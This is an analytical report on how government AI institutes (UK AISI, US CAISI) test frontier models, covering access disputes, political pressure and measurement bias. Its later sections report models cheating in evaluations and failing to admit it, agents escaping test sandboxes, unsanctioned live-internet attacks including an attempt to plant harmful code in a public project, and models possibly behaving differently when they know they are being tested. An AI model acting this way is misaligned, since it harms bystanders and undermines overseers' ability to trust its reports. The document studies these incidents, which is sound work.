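The request also covered models already on the market. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day. AISI could presumably have tried the public versions like any other customer, but it would have missed the chance to report problems before launch, and it could not have bought the versions without safeguards.

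Outsiders still don't know whether the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. Mint treats Anthropic's decision as compliance with the White House, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. The company may have had its own reasons after the June order that barred foreigners from its models.

British ministers spent the following weeks lobbying the US government and the companies. On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes this as a reversal of the White House's position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's report to a newspaper story on October 11. The gap was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Nobody has published the date of the White House's request.

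Narayan named only one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had not mentioned Google. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It was therefore unclear from the announcement which models AISI had missed or regained. In November, however, AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra without its cybersecurity safeguards on Zero Energy, so at least OpenAI was sharing sensitive versions again.

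The White House seems to have got what it wanted by asking, though after the June order neither company could be sure that refusing would have no consequences. A developer can therefore deny AISI access to a model for its own reasons or because the US government has persuaded it to. Britain could only negotiate, and Narayan conceded that a country reliant on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

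The dispute also gives AISI a reason for tact that it did not have when developers alone decided who could test their models. If AISI found a serious fault in a model that American officials had already reviewed, it would embarrass a government whose goodwill it needs. There is no sign that AISI has held back for this reason.

### Does AISI publish results that developers dislike?

If AISI had become too friendly with developers, it would avoid publishing results that hurt them, so its record can be used to partly check whether this has happened. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people will install. OpenAI had started selling Astra as its flagship 25 days earlier, so it almost certainly didn't want a government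 body to report that the model behaved worse than its predecessors.

AISI published this unwelcome result four days after Politico's report, when it had strong reason to be careful with OpenAI. OpenAI still gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra afterwards, so in this case, at least, AISI did not lose its access by publishing.

The result could have been more damaging to OpenAI. It concerned simulations, it came a week after OpenAI had itself disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and it was too late to influence the launch. A finding that forced OpenAI to postpone Astra would have been much stronger evidence of the institute's independence.

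Other AISI publications support the same conclusion. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method for breaking the best-defended AI systems, and in July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. On October 23, less than two weeks after ministers announced that access had been restored, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack during one of AISI's own tests. AISI would probably have waited longer to publish this if it were afraid of Anthropic.

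Nobody outside AISI can say how much it leaves out of what it publishes. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. A Times reporter watched AISI's testers get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. Naming it might have led criminals to use it. But because it wasn't named, the company's customers didn't learn that the product they used was the one in the test, and its competitors came under the same suspicion.

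CEPA says that AISI has evaluated more than 30 leading models and praises it for publishing its methods and findings through Inspect, its free testing software. Inspect is valuable because it lets other people build and run tests, but it doesn't include the results of AISI's own tests. The titles and summaries of AISI's blog posts name only about a dozen models that it has tested. Some other results appear elsewhere, such as in developers' system cards, where the developer influences how they are presented. The rest may be dull, dangerous to publish or embarrassing to a company, and outsiders can't tell which.

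AISI's choice of what to publish is open to the same doubt as a developer's. Readers have good reason to believe a bad result from AISI, because it had something to lose by publishing it. But if AISI publishes nothing about a model, they can't tell whether it found no problem, reported one privately, or never received the model.

Parliament could in principle ask about the unpublished work, but it has had trouble arranging a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated September 7, 2026, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The government dissolved AISI's department during those two months, which may explain some of the delay. The letter still suggests that AISI responds to ministers much faster than to MPs.

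### The Ada Lovelace Institute's assessment

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that studies data and AI, assessed AISI in July 2026. It found that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and had little connection to any regulator's work, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. The institute wants a new regulator with powers over developers, so it had a reason to stress the gap. This also makes its praise for AISI's technical work more persuasive. The White House's request two months later confirmed its warning about voluntary access.

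OpenAI chose to fix the weaknesses AISI had reported in GPT-5 before it released the model. When AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was more prone to unsanctioned attacks than earlier models, customers had already been using the model for more than three weeks, and AISI had no power to make OpenAI change it.

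## What happens when a government has its own stake in the result?

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, earns nothing from the models it tests, but it can still have a stake in the results. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, and since June 2025 its official duties have included defending American technology abroad.

### Political control of CAISI

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Trump administration has since reshaped it, but the evidence for what officials did varies in quality.

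| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the institute and gives it new duties | Published statement |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the director's job within days | The department confirms the change; the reported motive rests on unnamed officials |
| May 2026 | A notice of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappears from the department's website | The notice survives elsewhere; unnamed sources say the White House ordered its removal |
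| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns | Named department spokesperson |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to take in three senior CAISI officials | Unnamed officials |
| November 2026 | News emerges that officials asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

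The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's new duties. CAISI must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The same office must also compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries.

When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, its everyday work changed less than its mission. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* says its main role stayed more or less the same, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for national security risks. Oduro's *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) objects that the old institute was also meant to work with universities and civil society, whereas CAISI became "industry's primary point of contact".

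Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into a safety testing agency, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to have the narrower role of working out what a good evaluation looks like, so that industry could run the tests itself. NIST has expertise in measurement, but this plan would leave developers testing their own products.

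Accounts conflict about the departure of Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that it chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic.

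A government could reasonably worry about a former Anthropic researcher judging Anthropic's models. It could deal with this by having him sell any shares, as AISI's chair did, or by keeping him out of decisions about the company. If the unnamed officials are right about the motive, CAISI's staff have learned that they can lose their jobs over a connection with Anthropic.

Fall resigned after three months. Commerce spokesperson Benno Kass confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), but the department gave no reason (Quartz, 2026). In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. The department has confirmed only that Fall resigned.

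### The order to stop publishing

The main account of the June instruction is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its unnamed sources say that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing while the government put a new executive order into effect. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

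Trump signed the order on June 2. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, explains that the order directs the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

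There is a good argument for some secrecy. A detailed public account of what a model can break into could help attackers choose their tools, and security agencies can test models against methods they can't reveal. Budd, a Republican, accepts that security agencies need to be involved, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible because outside researchers build on its findings. His request carries some weight because he was asking his own party's administration to change course.

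CAISI still released some assessments in July, including one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Either the instruction had exceptions or officials relaxed it. But the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

### The case for moving closer to the White House

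In October a White House official told the news site The Information that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier. Both accounts come from unnamed officials, but the second suggests that the department was at least partly willing to share control of CAISI with the White House.

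Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, as Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan. It also needs the prominence, because accurate tests do little good if the people in charge ignore them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's June order took it offline, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on that decision.

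Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI result. But Cairncross, one of the two officials due to supervise the CAISI staff, runs the office that asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. CAISI's leaders would find it harder to publish a result that embarrassed the White House if they reported to it.

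### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI's first large comparison of American and Chinese AI came out on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran them on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. When CAISI tried a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

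Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own scores support only part of this. In a report on another Chinese model that December, CAISI published these percentages:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
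| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 throughout, but it beat Opus 4 at mathematics. It also beat gpt-oss on every test in the table except the two in cybersecurity. Gpt-oss is the closest American equivalent because it is also open-weight. "Trailing far behind" describes the gap to the best American model in cybersecurity, but not to American AI in general.

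Lutnick's warning about foreign AI also goes beyond the evidence, because CAISI compared one Chinese company with two American ones. Its jailbreak results are a good reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but they don't cover French or Canadian ones. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) draws attention to the phrase "adversary AI", which labels the developer an enemy before the reader has seen a score. For its political test, CAISI counted Chinese government narratives, as the White House had asked in its AI Action Plan, so the figure can't show whether American models have political biases of their own.

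CAISI's price claim depends on which model it chose for comparison. CAISI said one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than GPT-5.

### Two later tests of Chinese models

The December report was about Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. K2 had the highest score of any model on one mathematics test, but it was well behind GPT-5 in cybersecurity. CAISI described it as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits the two models' equal scores on Cybench better than K2's 14-point gain on CVE-Bench.

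Another tester, the AI ranking company Artificial Analysis, gave K2 a better result, placing it second in the world behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). The two results are compatible because a model that is excellent at mathematics and science can rank highly overall even if it is weaker at hacking. Both testers also found K2 stronger than earlier open-weight models.

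CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price that met its criteria, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. This finding didn't suit Lutnick's message. An office that only wanted to promote American products would have left it out or looked for a more flattering comparison.

CAISI also estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap had appeared to be about two months. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose tests after seeing the scores.

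CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). On CAISI's rescaled ability scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

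A single ability score does not show differences between subjects. V4 was within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A customer who needs help with mathematics could reasonably ignore most of the eight-month gap.

UK AISI's results give some independent support. It found that V4 and GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of about four months that falls within AISI's range. Both institutes found the Chinese models behind, but AISI also found that they were catching up.

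### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot AI released the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known Chrome flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

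The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven.

The institutes called their results preliminary and disclosed several weaknesses. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. They also capped K3 at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt at the network. Some online commenters objected that K3 uses a lot of tokens and might have done better with more. The objection is plausible, because AISI has separately found that raising such caps changes measured ability, but nobody knows how much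 K3 would have gained.

The institutes did not name the American models, and K3 looks far behind or fairly close depending on which one it is compared with. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment gives ExploitBench scores of 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. K3's 32% would be 25 points behind Mythos Preview but only 6 behind Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint one.

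The institutes also tested the American models without their outer safeguards, in versions that ordinary customers can't use. K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits. For an attacker without special access, K3 might therefore be more useful than a stronger American model that refuses to help.

Lutnick cited the K3 assessment as a sign of American dominance in AI. AISI's participation makes the underlying measurements more credible, since Britain has less to gain from American dominance. But the two institutes worked together, so their results don't count as two independent tests. Press reports such as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* draw on the same results, so they aren't independent evidence either. AISI planned to run its own broader tests once the weights were public. A researcher quoted by Khanna gives some outside support on safeguards,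 saying that K3 lacked the guardrails to keep it from cheating or escaping a test environment.

### Whose interest is it?

A developer wants its own model to look better than every rival's. A government that wants its national industry to succeed has a reason to favor domestic models over foreign ones, but not to favor OpenAI over Google. CAISI's comparisons between American and Chinese models therefore need more caution than a comparison between two American companies would.

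If the White House is hostile to Anthropic, a CAISI finding that Claude is more dangerous than ChatGPT deserves extra scrutiny. But a finding that Claude is safer would be unusually persuasive, because CAISI's staff would have some reason to fear publishing it.

Security policy is harder to allow for because officials can have conflicting motives. Those who want tighter control of AI benefit when a model looks dangerous, but they may also want to hide how dangerous it is from other countries. The administration's own advisers also disagree about testing. According to the Wall Street Journal, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more, while David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. These officials may want different results, so readers can't assume that the government as a whole wants a particular score.

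### Why silence distorts the record

Suppose CAISI tests 100 models and 30 have a serious flaw. Its tests are perfect, and it normally publishes 24 of the 30 flaws. It publishes nothing about the other 76 models, 6 of which are flawed. A reader who sees no warning about a model can put the chance of a serious flaw at about 8%.

If CAISI then stops publishing, readers see no warning about any of the 100 models, and the risk for each is 30%. Someone who hasn't heard about the halt will still take the lack of a warning as good news and underestimate the risk by almost three quarters, even though every test was sound and nobody published a false statement.

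A partial halt can also distort comparisons. If half of the flawed models are American and CAISI publishes only its findings about Chinese ones, readers will see up to 15 Chinese flaws and no American ones. CAISI's real record partly fits this pattern. In late 2024 it published joint evaluations with AISI of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the five assessments from 2025 and 2026 described above all focus on Chinese models. They include American models for comparison, so readers do learn something about those models' abilities.

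Most of CAISI's work was unpublished even before June. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the notice that later disappeared, says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI may have had good reasons to keep many of these private, since developers share unreleased models in confidence. But the less CAISI publishes, the more the public depends on developers' own reports. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing or kept its findings secret.

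Some of the missing results would probably have embarrassed Chinese developers, so readers can't correct for the gaps by assuming that every unpublished result is bad for American companies. In its report on Kimi K2, CAISI said the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such figures, although under the AI Action Plan it is supposed to publish them "as appropriate". Khanna asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future models for this. As an opposition politician, Khanna has a reason to find fault, but anyone can check that the figures are missing.

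## Does independence make an evaluation accurate?

AISI and CAISI sell no models, but their measurements can still be wrong. An accurate evaluation needs a tester who is free to report any result, has access to the model and to the facts needed to interpret its scores, and is good at testing. "Independent" means only that the tester has no stake in the result, though people often use the word as if it also covered access and skill. A university laboratory may be skilled and independent but have only the public version of a model. A developer has access and usually skill but isn't independent. A new government office could be independent and receive the full model but still write a bad test.

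### Bias and random error

In statistics, bias is error that goes in the same direction every time. Random error can go in either direction, depending on chance factors such as which tasks happen to be in a test.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of hacking tasks. Its developer wants it to look less dangerous and picks settings that lower the score by 5 points. The developer runs thousands of tasks, so luck hardly matters, and it reports 55%. An outside tester has no such motive but has time for only 20 tasks, chosen at random. Over many such tests, the outsider's scores would average 60%, so they are unbiased, but their standard deviation would be about 11 points.

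| Outsider's score | Chance | Who is closer to the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | The outsider |
| 55% or 65% | 33% | Neither |
| 50% or lower, 70% or higher | 49% | The developer |

If the outsider ran 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its estimate would fall to about 2 points. Its estimate would then be closer to the true figure than the developer's about 98% of the time, but the developer's would stay 5 points too low however many tasks it ran.

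A tester with no motive to skew the results can still produce biased ones, because a method can push every result in the same direction. If ten honest outsiders all stop a model too early, all ten scores will be too low, and averaging them won't correct the error.

### What developers know

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Its investigation used material that no outsider has. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved the internet. It searched for a cause in training data going back to the Claude 4 series. It also compared a model's written reasons with signs of what was happening inside the model. AISI can re-run a model in a simulation, but when it studied cheating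 that month, it did not have full access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models.

All this information doesn't guarantee that a developer will test for the right things. Anthropic concedes that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

Outsiders also have less time. In 2024 AISI described three levels of testing, with a worrying result at one level triggering the next. Automated tests took a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard evaluation added manual work and some attacks by experts, and took one to two weeks. The most thorough level could include studies of how much a model helps volunteers, and took several weeks.

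Using quick tests to decide which models get better ones saves effort, but the quick tests are the least accurate. If they miss a model's ability, nobody may look further. AISI recognised this problem and called it an open question. It also said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out anything near a model's full ability.

### How long the model is allowed to work

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task, which keeps costs down and makes results comparable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the cap can matter. It measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate falls below a set level, here 80%. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

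The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a cap cuts those off first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A failure under a smaller cap would have reflected the budget more than the model's ability. But extra tokens don't help on every task. Every model stopped improving within the usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which a model can't easily check its own work.

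Newer models gain more from a bigger token budget than older ones, so a fixed cap also makes progress look slower. Over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons seemed to double every four months under the lower cap, a slope 60% steeper would mean they doubled every 2.5 months.

A developer can give a model a generous budget, as OpenAI did in its browser test of GPT-6 Astra, but readers need to know the budget no matter who ran the test.

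### An estimate that kept changing

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and in May AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. The difference matters to anyone planning defences, because the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months and almost 6-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

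Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure how good those models were. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also checked whether any one model was distorting the trend. Leaving any one out kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check could not show how models that didn't exist yet would change the trend.

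Other outsiders got different numbers. AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. These estimates imply growth of about four to seven times a year. Some of the difference comes from testing different skills, and Lyptus also used a lower standard of reliability, 50%. All three groups use the same basic method, so they may share its faults.

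AISI's earlier estimates, like its Zero Energy prediction, turned out too low, so a motive to exaggerate danger can't explain its revisions. Small samples, tight budgets and a fast-moving subject explain these errors better.

### Models that cheat

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 21, 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task's rules or scope don't allow. In a typical hacking test, the model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. It can cheat by looking for a published solution online or by attacking the software that runs the test. An automatic marker that checks only the final answer will still give the model full credit.

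If a model can solve 50 out of 100 tasks honestly and passes 10 of the others by cheating, it will score 60. A tester can't correct the score just by failing every run that involved cheating, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

All five models in the study cheated or tried to, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that can miss some. When asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

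AISI says that its staff read the records of all its published capability tests and that, to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the results. They may have missed some cheating, however. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking for cheating takes time that outside testers lack before a release.

AISI staff set up one test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and attempted to get into AISI's testing systems from a service on the open internet. It did no damage, and AISI tightened its security.

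### The July 2026 incident

Four days after AISI published that study, agents in another of its tests began to act against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
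|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The worst was an attempt to slip harmful code into a public software project, which a human reviewer rejected. AISI found that none of the actions caused harm, but said several came close.

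The cause was partly the models, which pursued a hard task by means nobody had asked for, and partly AISI's own decisions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, as testers commonly do, but had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

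Such mistakes weaken the measurement as well as harming the bystanders. Failing an impossible task shows nothing about the limits of a model's ability, and if the model breaks the rules while attempting one, a reader can't easily tell how it would behave on a fair task.

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, so outsiders lost some of AISI's scrutiny when it would have been most useful to them.

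### Who was candid?

AISI disclosed the incident about a week after discovering it. It could hardly have kept the incident secret, because strangers had seen the harmful code and AISI had to contact GitHub, the platform that hosted the project. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just admitted to similarVincidents, which made the admission less embarrassing. Stronger evidence of AISI's candour is that it also disclosed the faulty prompts and the lack of purpose-built monitoring, which no outsider could have known about and which make it look careless.

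The report still puts AISI in a good light where it can. It correctly says that AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had begun on July 25 and the alarm came on July 28. It also calls the test a "controlled evaluation", although the agents sent messages to strangers. And AISI uses its own failure to argue for its work by presenting the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover.

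The developers' disclosures that summer had similar strengths and weaknesses:

| Organisation | Main cause it gave at first | Review by METR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents used an unknown software flaw to escape a test | Published by the end of August |
| Anthropic | An outside tester's faulty set-up | Agreement signed by September |
| AISI | Its own set-up and the models' persistence | Planned in August, with the scope still undecided |

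Anthropic's first disclosure is in one way better evidence of candour than AISI's, because the company might have escaped notice by saying nothing. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion until the company told them.

Anthropic's first explanation was too favorable to Claude. In July it said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. It also reported a fourth incident, which its original search of about 141,000 records had missed. Staff found the missing records while collecting material for METR, before the outside review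 had begun, so the prospect of that review made Anthropic's own account more complete.

AISI had been more careful about the same question, saying in its first report that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also started searching its old tests for similar behaviour and had scanned around 40,000 records. That is far fewer than Anthropic eventually searched, but AISI runs far fewer tests.

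The outside tester in Anthropic's case was Irregular, the private lab that later tested GPT-6 Astra. IT Pro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was also involved in incidents with OpenAI's and Meta's models. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. When several developers hire the same tester, one error can affect all their results, and readers may mistake agreement among those results for independent confirmation.

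On October 23 AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did in AISI's test. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, the model began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic's figure is damaging to its own product. AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), also found the problem most pronounced in Mythos 5, but saw similar behaviour in models from other developers.

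According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because training has improved or because the models realise someone is testing them. In September Anthropic had suggested that better training reduced the faulty reasoning, which suits a company selling the newer models, though it warned that they might behave differently outside a simulation. AISI has no product to defend, but it can't inspect the training to find out which explanation is right.

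## What did the developer, the government and outsiders find about Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, on April 7, 2026, which started a more basic dispute over whether the model was as good at hacking as the company said. Over about the next two months, AISI, several security companies, an open-source maintainer and a research group produced evidence on this, so readers can compare many kinds of source on a single model.

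### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks that the software's makers did not know about. The model had found nearly all of them without human steering, and they included some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic concluded that AI could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws.

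Anthropic kept the model off general sale. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In the system card, Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Readers therefore can't check the decision against a published threshold.

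Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) gave an even larger number than the announcement, reporting that the model can find "tens of thousands" of flaws. The story draws on an interview with Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities. Both numbers may be right, because the announcement counts flaws that the model had already found, while Axios described what it could find. But someone who read only the Axios story could easily have overestimated the number already found by a factor of ten.

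### Finding flaws and exploiting them

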